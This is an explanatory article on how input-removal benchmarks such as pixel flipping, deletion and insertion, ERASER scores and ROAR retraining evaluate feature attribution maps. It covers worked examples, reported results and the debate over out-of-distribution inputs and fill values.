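# What input-removal benchmarks for feature attribution measure

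## How does a removal test work?

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of a trained machine learning model. They score each feature of an input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word in a sentence, by how much it mattered to the model's output. The scores for one input form an attribution map. Different methods often produce different maps for the same prediction, so researchers need a way to tell better maps from worse ones. In a common approach, the removal test, they delete the features with the highest scores and measure how far the model's performance falls.

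*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that confidently labels a photograph as an albatross. An attribution method scores every pixel, and the highest scores fall on the bird's face, especially the eye and the beak. For text, a classifier might give the review "A truly wonderful film" a 90% probability of being positive. An attribution map for that prediction might score "wonderful" at 0.55, "truly" at 0.20, "film" at 0.10 and "A" at 0.02.

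### The methods under test

Seven methods come up again and again in this literature.

- The input gradient is the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. A large value marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it with a single backward pass through the network.
- Guided Backprop, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), makes the same backward pass but also sets negative gradients to zero at each rectified linear unit, a network element that passes positive values and blocks negative ones.
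- Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), moves in a straight line from a reference input, such as a black image, to the real one. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies each pixel's average by the amount that pixel changed. The scores then add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the two ends.
- SmoothGrad, from *SmoothGrad* (2017), adds random noise to the image many times over, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps.
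- SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, so positive and negative values cannot cancel.
- VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps. Since a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, VarGrad amounts to SmoothGrad-Squared minus the square of SmoothGrad.
- Grad-CAM, from *Grad-CAM* (2016), works on a late layer of the network, where each channel is a coarse grid of detected patterns. As the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) sets out the steps, it averages the gradient over each channel to get a weight, adds up the weighted channels and keeps the positive part. Enlarging the result to the size of the image gives a blurry heat map.

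The three noise-based methods are wrappers: they can go around the input gradient, Guided Backprop or Integrated Gradients.

### Why a test is needed

An attribution map can't be checked against the true importance of each feature, because nobody knows the true importance. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that if it were known, there would be no need to estimate it.

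Human judgement is a poor substitute for a removal test because a network may use evidence that people wouldn't mark. People can draw a box around the car in a photograph, but the network may have recognised the car partly from the road. A map that correctly highlighted the road would then score lower against the box, as Petsiuk, Das and Saenko point out in *RISE* (2018). Similarly, a handwritten 3 lacks the strokes that close the left side of an 8, so blank pixels on the left are evidence for a 3, even though no outline of the digit would include them.

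An attribution map's appearance can also mislead. Guided Backprop draws crisp outlines of objects, which once seemed to show that the network could locate them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) reports that when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, the Guided Backprop map became noisier but kept the outlines.

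Theory helps somewhat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects several sets of axioms that each single out Integrated Gradients. But each proof assumes a particular class of methods and a particular path from reference to input, so a reader who doubts those choices need not accept the result.

Researchers want a map to be faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour on a particular input. Removal tests try to measure this by experiment. If the model depended on a feature, removing that feature should change the output.

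### One test, step by step

The tester ranks the features by score and marks the top few for deletion. The mask records which features are deleted and which are kept. An image classifier needs a value at every pixel, so the tester fills the deleted pixels with, for example, black, the average colour of the dataset, a blurred copy of the image or random noise. The tester runs the altered input through the model and records the output for the originally predicted class, then repeats this with larger shares deleted, often until nothing of the original is left. The tester then plots the model's output against the share deleted and summarises the curve as one number, the area under or over it.

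Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the image after k deletions as

I⁽ᵏ⁾ = I ⊙ (1 − M⁽ᵏ⁾) + I₀ ⊙ M⁽ᵏ⁾

Here I is the original image and I₀ is the fill image. The mask M⁽ᵏ⁾ is 1 at the k highest-scoring pixels and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The formula uses only the order of the scores, so two maps that rank the pixels identically get identical results, even if one scores the top pixel at twice the second and the other scores it only one per cent higher.

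The film review illustrates the whole procedure. Map A, given above, has the order "wonderful", "truly", "film", "A". Map B, an alternative, has the order "film", "A", "truly", "wonderful". A neutral placeholder replaces each deleted word, and the table shows invented probabilities of "positive".

| Words deleted | Map A, highest scores first | Map A, lowest scores first | Map B, highest scores first |
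|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A removal test can delete the highest-scored features first, which is called MoRF ("most relevant first"), or the lowest-scored first, which is called LeRF ("least relevant first"). If the attribution map is good, the model's output falls early and steeply under MoRF but stays nearly level under LeRF until the last few deletions.

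Map A scores better, with an average drop over the five rows of (0 + 0.30 + 0.38 + 0.40 + 0.40) / 5 = 0.296, against (0 + 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.40) / 5 = 0.106 for map B. Both end at 0.50 because the order of removal makes no difference once every word is gone. Deleting almost anything eventually causes some drop, so testers usually also run a random ranking as a control.

### The standard scores

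Pixel flipping is the earliest of the widely used removal tests. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach and colleagues (2015) used it on handwritten digits to test layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output back through the network one layer at a time so that the pixel scores add up to that output. Pixels ranged from −1 (white) to 1 (black), and flipping one multiplied its value by −1. Across 1,011 threes and 983 fours, flipping the highest-scoring pixels made the prediction for the true digit fall sharply, while flipping pixels with scores near zero made it fall only slowly.

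That is decent evidence that the scores separated pixels that mattered from pixels that did not. But flipping pixels can add strokes to a digit as well as delete them. When Bach and colleagues flipped only the high-scoring blank pixels of a 3, the new strokes turned it into an 8, even though the high scores were in the right places. They also warned that photographs would be harder, since a grey box hides a flower well enough but does little to hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

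Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, took the idea to photographs and gave it the formula that many later papers use, the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = average over images of [1 / (L + 1)] × Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ]

The function f is the model's score for the class, x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact image, and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k deletions in MoRF order. A larger value is better. The 0.296 for map A is this value for a single input with L = 4.

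In the experiments, each deletion replaced a 9 × 9 block of pixels with uniform random noise, and the test stopped after 100 blocks, or 15.7% of the image. Samek and colleagues chose noise because they wanted a region to count as relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the score. On 5,040 images from each of three datasets, layer-wise relevance propagation had the largest area. The input gradient did worse than a random ranking on one of the three. Samek and colleagues attributed the gradient's weakness partly to what it measures. A gradient shows which changes would make an image more or less car-like, and that can differ from which parts of the image are evidence of a car.

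Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores, deletion and insertion, that run the process to the end on one image at a time. Deletion removes pixels in MoRF order and measures the area under the class-probability curve, so a smaller area is better. Insertion starts from an image with its detail removed and restores the original pixels, highest-scored pixels first, so a larger area is better. With straight lines joining the points, map A has a deletion area of 0.58 and an insertion area of 0.82. In this toy case, the insertion curve is the LeRF column read from bottom to top, because a review with only "wonderful" in place is the same as one with the other three words deleted.

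The equivalence holds only if both tests use the same fill value, and Petsiuk and colleagues used different ones. For insertion they began with a blurred copy of the image, because on a plain canvas the classifier can mistake an oval patch of restored pixels for a balloon. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so blurring barely lowers the score. Both choices have sensible reasons, but they were also based partly on which fill moved the scores in the desired direction. The blurred canvas raised every method's insertion score, and the stated aim in deletion was to fool the classifier as quickly as possible, which is different from removing information without adding any.

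On ImageNet photographs, with a standard network called ResNet-50, their own method, RISE, scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, while Grad-CAM scored 0.123 and 0.677. RISE rates a pixel by the model's average output over thousands of randomly masked images in which that pixel stays visible. RISE therefore builds its maps from the same kind of experiment that the test runs, which probably gives it some advantage.

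These areas are easy to overinterpret. The albatross has a deletion area of 0.27, which Hama and colleagues take to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier no longer recognizes the albatross at all. This would be exact only if the probability stayed at 1 up to that point and then dropped straight to 0. A curve that fell quickly at first and then slowly could have the same area.

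For text, the usual pair is comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined for a benchmark of seven language datasets. Both apply to a rationale r, a set of words put forward as the reason for a prediction:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

In both lines, m is the probability that the model assigns to the class it originally predicted. With "wonderful" as the rationale, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the probability substantially, and low sufficiency, because the probability stays close to its original value when the model sees only the rationale. The name "sufficiency" can mislead, since a low score means that the words suffice. Comprehensiveness is negative when removing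 the rationale raises the probability.

An attribution map has no built-in cut-off between the rationale and the other words. For each dataset, DeYoung and colleagues therefore took as many top-scoring words as human annotators marked on average. To avoid depending on one cut-off, they also averaged the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens (words or pieces of words). The film reviews in the benchmark average 774 tokens, so their cut-offs range from about 8 to 387 tokens.

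All these scores come from fixed-model tests, which run the original model unchanged on the altered inputs. The main alternative is to train a new model on altered data, as Hooker and colleagues do in ROAR (Remove And Retrain).

Fixed-model scores remain standard. Schinagl and colleagues (2026) call deletion and insertion common and widely used, and they train a network to produce maps that do well on them. Sorting pixels is not a smooth operation, so they replace it with a smooth approximation that the training signal can pass through. Their training also needs measures against what they call pixel-level shortcut artifacts, which suggests that a map can do well on these scores in more than one way.

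In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, a paper on heat maps for brain scans and everyday photographs, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) dropped two older measures after other researchers found a flaw in them. They kept deletion and insertion as their tests of faithfulness, but acknowledged that such tests create inputs the model has never seen. Shanklin and colleagues use three measures, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, to show that criteria for faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

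### What a falling score might reflect

Two ideas from statistics help explain what a drop could mean. The data distribution, P(X,Y), is the probability of each combination of input X and label Y in the source of the data. Suppose that in a collection of bird photographs, 45% show a seabird over water, 45% a land bird over land, 5% a seabird over land, and 5% a land bird over water. These percentages are the data distribution for background and label. A photograph with a flat grey rectangle in place of the background has practically no probability under this distribution, so it is called out-of-distribution.

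Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the number of bits that knowing one variable reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) × log₂ [ p(x,y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

The sum runs over all combinations. In the bird collection, half the labels are "seabird", so there is one bit of uncertainty about the label before seeing the input. Let X be the background alone. The two matching combinations contribute 0.45 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25) ≈ 0.38 each, and the two mismatched ones 0.05 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ −0.12 each, for a total of about 0.53 bits. The total would be one bit if background and label always matched, and zero if they were unrelated.

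The 0.53 bits are a property of the photographs and do not depend on the model. A network that identified birds only by beak shape, for example, would not use the background.

Suppose an attribution map ranks the water in the background highest, and accuracy falls when a tester paints it grey. One possible reason is model reliance, meaning that this particular network was using the water. Another is information content, meaning that the water carried information about the label that the remaining pixels lack. In that case, even a new network trained on the grey versions would do worse.

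The third possibility is an artefact of the deletion, in which the grey paint itself causes the error. Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce a case in which researchers blanked out square patches in a photograph of a flatworm, and a ResNet-50 classified the result as a crossword puzzle. The model misclassified the image whether the missing patches were the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring or randomly selected.

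## Why retrain the model after removing inputs?

A network's accuracy carries over to new images only if they resemble the ones it was trained on. The network that misclassified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle had probably seen no photographs with squares missing during training. A drop in accuracy on altered images may therefore occur because the images are unfamiliar, rather than because evidence was removed. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argued in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, the workshop version of their ROAR paper, that this problem undermines fixed-model tests in general.

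A neutral-looking fill value doesn't solve this problem. A flat grey may be statistically independent of the label, since it is the same in every altered image, but the original network couldn't learn this because it was trained only on intact images. In those images, a grey region was part of the scene, perhaps a road or a wall. Hooker and colleagues therefore argue that a fill value is uninformative only to a model whose training images included it. In their notation, the original network learned from p(y, x), the distribution of labels and intact images, while a fixed-model test scores it on p(y, xᴹ), where xᴹ is an altered image. They therefore train a new network on altered images, so that the training and test data come from the same distribution.

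### The ROAR protocol

The test runs as follows.

1. Train a network on the original images. Compute an attribution map for every image in both the training set and the test set.
2. Rank the pixels of each image by score. Replace the top fraction with the channel mean, which is the average red, green and blue of a sample of the dataset.
3. Train a new network of the same architecture on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
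4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat the training five times and average the results, because different random starts give slightly different networks.

The tester does all this separately with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed. Lower accuracy is better. If A(g, t) is the accuracy after retraining with fraction t removed according to ranking g, then g beats a random ranking at that fraction when

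A(g, t) < A(random, t)

Nobody knows how far accuracy should fall when the truly most important half of the pixels is removed, so a ROAR score is meaningful only when compared with other ROAR scores.

Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 on three photo datasets: ImageNet (1,000 object categories), Birdsnap (bird species) and Food101 (101 dishes). Their base methods were the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. They tested each one alone, with its scores squared, and inside the SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad wrappers.

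The experiment also included two controls, a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which is a fixed formula that marks pixels where brightness changes sharply. The filter uses neither the network nor the label, so its score gives an idea of how well a map can do by tracing edges alone.

Most earlier removal tests altered fewer than 6,000 images, whereas ROAR on ImageNet alters 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images for every ranking and every fraction. Hooker and colleagues give full figures for 14 rankings. Those figures alone required 2,100 trainings, because they cover three datasets, five fractions, five runs, and a second variant that keeps pixels instead of removing them.

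### What random deletion does

The random control produced the best evidence for retraining. With 90% of ImageNet pixels removed at random, a retrained network classified 63.53% of test images correctly, compared with 76.68% for a network trained and tested on clean images. Without retraining, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, where guessing among the 1,000 categories would give 0.1%. In the workshop experiments, a retrained network kept 45.40% accuracy even with 99% of the pixels removed.

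So few pixels are probably enough because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. ResNet-50 normally takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so a random tenth is about 5,000 pixels scattered over the whole scene. A 71 × 71 thumbnail has roughly as many pixels, and people can recognise a good deal in it.

Missing information therefore can't explain the original network's near-total failure, because the images still contained enough for 63.53% accuracy. When the gradient, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop chose the pixels, accuracy also fell much further without retraining than with it, at every fraction removed.

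Strange inputs may not account for the whole 63-point gap. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), which introduced another attribution method and made early use of ROAR, points out that a retrained network can also learn to use visible cues that the original ignored. Some of the recovered accuracy may come from these cues, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of strange inputs.

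### How the attribution methods scored

The next table shows accuracy, in per cent, after retraining with the top 90% of pixels removed. The last two rows use the input gradient as the base method.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel edges | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Input gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
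| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

On all three datasets, removing the pixels that each of the three base methods scored highest lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random. It also lowered accuracy less than removing the pixels scored highest by a Sobel filter, which doesn't use the network. On Birdsnap, accuracy was 22 points higher after removing the top 90% of pixels according to Integrated Gradients than after removing a random 90%.

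The workshop text describes the base methods as worse than random at every fraction removed, but the later figures show Guided Backprop doing slightly better. With only 10% of inputs removed, it beat random deletion by 0.36 points on ImageNet, 0.60 on Food101 and 1.64 on Birdsnap. By 30%, it had lost that lead on all three datasets.

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad performed much better on ImageNet. The difference was already clear with 50% of inputs removed, when accuracy was 39.23% for VarGrad and 69.13% for random deletion. Results varied a lot between runs at 90% removal, where the workshop version reports 10.78% ± 7.85 for SmoothGrad-Squared. This hardly affects the conclusion, because accuracy under random deletion was more than 50 points higher.

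Which ingredient produces the gain? The workshop experiments took the gradient wrapper apart on ImageNet, again with 90% removed:

| Treatment of the input gradient | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 67.76 |
| Averaged over noisy copies (SmoothGrad) | 70.29 |
| Squared | 62.31 |
| Squared, then averaged (SmoothGrad-Squared) | 10.79 |
| Random ranking, for comparison | 63.71 |

Averaging alone made the gradient map score worse. Squaring alone took it from slightly worse than random to slightly better, and did the same for the other two base methods. Squaring removes the minus signs, so a strongly negative pixel moves from the bottom of the ranking to near the top. Hooker and colleagues concluded that the size of a score may matter more than its direction. But squaring alone improved the gradient's result by only 5.45 points, while squaring and averaging together improved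 it by 56.97, and they left this difference as an open question.

VarGrad is SmoothGrad-Squared without the contribution of the average gradient, yet it scores about as well. This suggests that most of the useful ranking comes from how much a pixel's gradient fluctuates under noise rather than from its average value.

Later papers offer several explanations for the pattern in these results. According to Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, it arises because informative pixels with negative scores are not deleted. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* notes that the positions of the missing pixels give the new network an additional cue, and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) suggests that smooth maps may have an advantage.

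### Keeping pixels instead of removing them

Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, Keep And Retrain (KAR). They kept the top-scoring fraction of pixels, replaced the rest with the channel mean and retrained the model. In this test, higher accuracy indicates a better attribution method.

Hooker and colleagues judged keeping pixels a weaker benchmark than ROAR because it barely separated the estimators. In the workshop experiments, the best and worst estimators were 7.08 points apart with 10% of pixels kept, compared with 59.6 points under ROAR with 90% removed. No estimator was best at every fraction either. The researchers inferred that it is easier to find pixels worth preserving than to find those whose removal most reduces accuracy. The random control fits this inference. If a random tenth of the pixels supports 63% accuracy, most selections will contain enough information for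 fairly accurate classification.

There is a more interesting way to read the two tests together. Removing the top 90% leaves the bottom 10%, so both tests train a network on a tenth of the pixels, taken from opposite ends of the ranking. These are the later ImageNet figures, with the difference worked out:

| Ranking | Top tenth kept | Bottom tenth kept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60 | 63.53 | 0.07 |
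| Input gradient | 67.63 | 66.75 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 70.38 | 68.20 | 2.18 |
| Guided Backprop | 71.03 | 70.38 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 63.25 | 11.09 | 52.16 |
| VarGrad | 53.38 | 10.41 | 42.97 |

The three base methods do find informative pixels, since their top tenth supports higher accuracy than a random tenth, but so does their bottom tenth. SmoothGrad-Squared's bottom tenth is almost useless to a new network, but its top tenth is no better than a random one, and VarGrad's is ten points worse. On Food101 and Birdsnap, the top tenth from either method beats a random tenth. Based on this table, SmoothGrad-Squared is the best choice for finding pixels that can safely be removed, and Guided Backprop is the best choice for finding a small set of pixels that is enough to classify the image.

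Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, turned this comparison into a benchmark of its own, DiffROAR:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k kept − accuracy with the bottom k kept

Each accuracy comes from a newly trained network. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the lower-ranked pixels are more useful than the higher-ranked ones. Shah and colleagues rank pixels by the absolute value of the input gradient. They found that gradients from ordinary networks can fail this test badly, though those from a small network trained on photographs of house numbers passed at every fraction. Gradients from adversarially trained networks, which are trained to resist small deliberate changes to the input, passed consistently.

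Cai and colleagues dispute the verdict on KAR. They argue that its narrow spread looked bad only because Hooker and colleagues compared signed maps with squared ones, which stretches the range of scores under ROAR. Their own experiments used only signed maps and left a tenth of the pixels in place. KAR separated three methods more widely than ROAR did on two of three datasets. On STL10, a set of small photographs, accuracies ranged from 60.42% to 71.99% under KAR and from 60.66% to 65.85% under ROAR.

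A wide spread between methods' scores is a questionable goal for a benchmark, because it can come from a side effect of the deletion and would then be meaningless. Cai and colleagues also favor KAR because it ranks Integrated Gradients first, as theory leads them to expect. This judges the benchmark by whether it picks the expected winner, which will not persuade anyone who doubts the theory.

### A different model

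Hooker and colleagues acknowledged an obvious drawback of retraining, which is that the network being tested is not the network that the maps explain. The two have the same architecture, but they were trained on different images and have different weights. Hooker and colleagues defend retraining by considering each possible outcome.

If accuracy drops after retraining, researchers who use these benchmarks consider it very likely that the removed inputs were informative to the original model, particularly when the drop is larger than the drop from removing inputs at random. They then credit the attribution method with identifying informative inputs.

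If accuracy doesn't drop after retraining, Hooker and colleagues see two possible explanations. The removed inputs may have been useless to the model, which includes inputs whose information the model can't use, as when a linear model is fitted to a curved relationship. In this case ROAR gives the intended answer. Or the inputs may be redundant because the same information remains elsewhere in the image. They argue that ROAR can detect redundancy too, and support this with a small experiment on artificial data.

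The first of these inferences is about the original network, but a drop in accuracy strictly shows only that a new network of the same type could not make up for what was deleted. The inference therefore assumes that the two networks use similar evidence. Shah and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and cite research showing that similar architectures tend to learn similar classifiers. The assumption is reasonable for two networks trained on the same images, but less safe when one of them has seen only a tenth of each image.

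In the second outcome, a correct attribution map gets a poor score. Suppose the seabird classifier relied on the water in the background and the map correctly highlighted it. After a tester paints over the water in every training image, a new network trained on those images may learn to use beaks instead and be nearly as accurate. The map then scores poorly because its score depends on how much accuracy drops.

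Hooker and colleagues recognised a version of this problem but thought it applied only to certain models. Their example is a decision stump, a minimal decision tree that ignores some of its inputs. If an ignored input duplicates a used one, a perfect ranking deletes the used input first, and the retrained model can stay accurate by using the duplicate. A random ranking may delete both and so appear better than the perfect one. In such cases, they recommend recomputing the attribution maps after each round of retraining. They thought this unnecessary for deep networks, in which every input can contribute to the output, and their experiments were too large to allow it.

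That exemption looks too generous. An input that can contribute may still contribute almost nothing. As Cai and colleagues point out, machine learning theory doesn't guarantee that a trained network uses every relevant feature.

### Use since 2019

Specialists still think well of ROAR. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* counts it and KAR among the more defensible criteria for faithfulness because they control for the shift in distribution. But far fewer papers use retraining than fixed-model tests. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations. It lists 75 for fixed-model tests guided by attribution scores and ten for tests with retrained models. Only three of the ten follow ROAR or a close variant. The other seven train a new model on the features that an explanation selected.

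When researchers limit or skip retraining, the usual reason is the computation it requires. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* used CIFAR-100 and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* used CIFAR-10, both collections of images only 32 pixels square. Hama and colleagues extended ROAR to regression on tabular data but ran it on only two of their attribution methods. Cai and colleagues propose a faster substitute that keeps the top-scoring pixels and retrains only the last layer of the original network. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, it is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also keeps most of the original model, which partly addresses the concern about testing a different one.

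The worse-than-random result, originally found with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, has held up on smaller datasets and with other networks. Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels from images in three datasets (handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and STL10), using a different network for each. On the digits, accuracy was 78.62% after random deletion, 88.93% with the gradient and 97.02% with Integrated Gradients. All three methods they tested did worse than random on every dataset, although Integrated Gradients was within half a percentage point of random on STL10. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* reports a similar result for Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop on CIFAR-10, where accuracy stayed level until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM did much better in that test.

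Researchers still use the test to evaluate new attribution methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that its variant of Integrated Gradients cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 30% with half the pixels removed, a larger drop than any competing method produced. It takes this as proof that the method finds the features essential to the model's decisions, a stronger interpretation than Hooker and colleagues gave.

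Medical researchers have used ROAR to choose an attribution method before drawing conclusions from its scores. In *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) applied ROAR to models that predict deaths in hospital, using data from 43,005 intensive-care stays. ArchDetect ranked first on every model, and they then used its scores to examine how far the predictions depended on patients' demographic features.

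Vidya, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data*, used ROAR to compare seven methods on brain scans from 884 people and found Integrated Gradients the most reliable. The same method did poorly on photographs, so a ROAR ranking from one kind of data is a poor guide to another. They concluded from the maps that regions for visual processing are genuine markers of autism. ROAR alone can't establish this, because accuracy would also fall if the deleted features predicted the diagnosis through some peculiarity of the dataset. Vidya and colleagues also offer other support, including agreement with independent genetic studies.

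Later papers have applied the method more loosely. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses tabular data on income and credit, averages the scores over all training examples, and removes the same columns from every row. This tests one overall ranking of the features rather than explanations of individual predictions. *Interpreting models interpreting brain dynamics* keeps the top-scoring features of brain scans and trains a support vector machine on them, a much simpler model than the network that produced the scores. If the new model performs well, the features are informative, but the result is even less closely tied to the original network. In *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, haematologists provide the ranking, so the test doesn't involve an attribution method.

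Other researchers have returned to testing the original model without retraining it. *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks* does this partly to save computing time. It also argues that accuracy after retraining shows the potential of inputs to be informative, whereas accuracy without retraining shows their importance to the model under test. Dembinsky and colleagues similarly describe retraining tests as measuring the average informativeness of the features a method selects, rather than the quality of any single explanation. *H-Sets* (2026) rejects ROAR because of the computation it requires, and deletion and insertion because of the artefacts they introduce. It uses ROAD instead, which keeps the original network and fills the deleted pixels with noisy estimates based on their neighbours, so that the altered image is closer to those the network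 was trained on.

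## Can the original model be tested fairly on inputs it has never seen?

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual objection to fixed-model tests needs repair. The objection is that nobody can tell whether a drop came from lost evidence or from unfamiliar inputs. For one trained model and one input, they see no doubt that replacing the features caused the drop. The model might well have answered differently if its training data had included such inputs, but it would then have been a different model from the one being tested.

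This explanation of the cause is right, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Someone reading an attribution map wants to know how much of the drop in accuracy came from losing the evidence and how much came from the fill, and a single comparison can't separate the two. The original ImageNet network had 0.5% accuracy, compared with 63.53% after retraining, which suggests that the fill can matter a great deal.

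### What an unfamiliar input measures

Hase and colleagues also want testers to avoid unfamiliar inputs, but for a different reason. They call an explanation "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, when people expect one kind of information from it and get another. People expect an attribution map to reflect how the model learned to treat features as evidence. But a trained model's behavior also depends on its random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and on its prior, the tendencies its designers built in before training. Both have some influence on familiar inputs and much more on unfamiliar ones, because the model had no similar examples to learn from.

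Their example uses BERT, a language model, trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary as positive or negative. The tester deletes a word by replacing it with MASK, a placeholder token. Each input has only one word, so every altered input is the same, and the importance of any word is

f(word) − f(MASK)

The dictionary contains no MASK entry, so nothing in the training data determined f(MASK). Suppose the model gives "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If one seed produces f(MASK) = 0.50, the word's importance is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, and if another produces f(MASK) = 0.90, its importance is 0.05. The two models could agree on every word in the dictionary and still get very different explanations. The scores that testers give to explanations can vary in the same way, since they also depend on outputs for altered inputs.

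This argument depends on what people expect from the test, so it has less force for those who expect something else. An engineer who wants to know how a camera system copes with dirt on the lens is interested in the effect of the grey patches themselves, which a fixed-model test measures directly. For the more common question of what a model learned to rely on, the argument seems sound.

### The fill value can change the winner

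Testers usually try to limit the problem by choosing a bland fill value, such as black or the dataset's mean colour. Another option is inpainting, in which a generative model fills the removed region with plausible content.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested how much deletion scores depend on the fill, which is the content that replaces the removed pixels. It scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using one ResNet-50 and eleven fills, including constant colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequency content. The ranking of the methods changed so much from one fill to another that a researcher could pick a fill to favour a particular method.

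The same thing happens in a linear model, where the mathematics is simple:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

In a linear model, replacing pixel i with a fill value cᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ), where xᵢ is the pixel's original value and wᵢ is its weight. The deletion area is smallest when the pixels whose replacement lowers the output most are removed first, so the best ranking depends on the fill values. With a black fill, every cᵢ is zero and the best ranking orders pixels by wᵢxᵢ. Picard and colleagues show that four methods produce this ranking in a linear model: the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients with a black reference, RISE, and occlusion, which scores a pixel by how much the output drops when only that pixel is covered.

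An invented example with two pixels shows the winner changing:

| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Weight | 1 | 2 |
| Drop with black fill (0) | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Drop with grey fill (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The best map ranks B first with a black fill and A first with a grey fill. With either a black or a grey reference, Integrated Gradients wins the test whose fill matches its reference and loses the other. Neither map is wrong about the model, because each compares the image with a different reference.

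Picard and colleagues also state that the input gradient and SmoothGrad become the best methods when the tester adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each deleted pixel. Their proof appears to have a sign error. This noise is positive on average, so adding it to a pixel with a positive weight raises the output. Ranking pixels by weight, largest first, would then give the worst deletion score rather than the best. The broader conclusion still holds, because changing a constant fill is enough to change which method scores best.

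#### Removing information makes images stranger

A good fill should remove information without making the image unlike those the network was trained on. Picard and colleagues measured removal by how far the fill lowered the network's logits, its raw class scores before they become probabilities. They measured how unusual the altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal features. Among the existing fills, those that removed more information also produced images further from the training images.

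This is roughly what one would expect, because a blurred patch keeps some of the photograph, whereas random noise destroys the regularities that make an image look natural. Most fills also weren't neutral inputs. When Picard and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 an image containing only the fill, it usually predicted some class with confidence.

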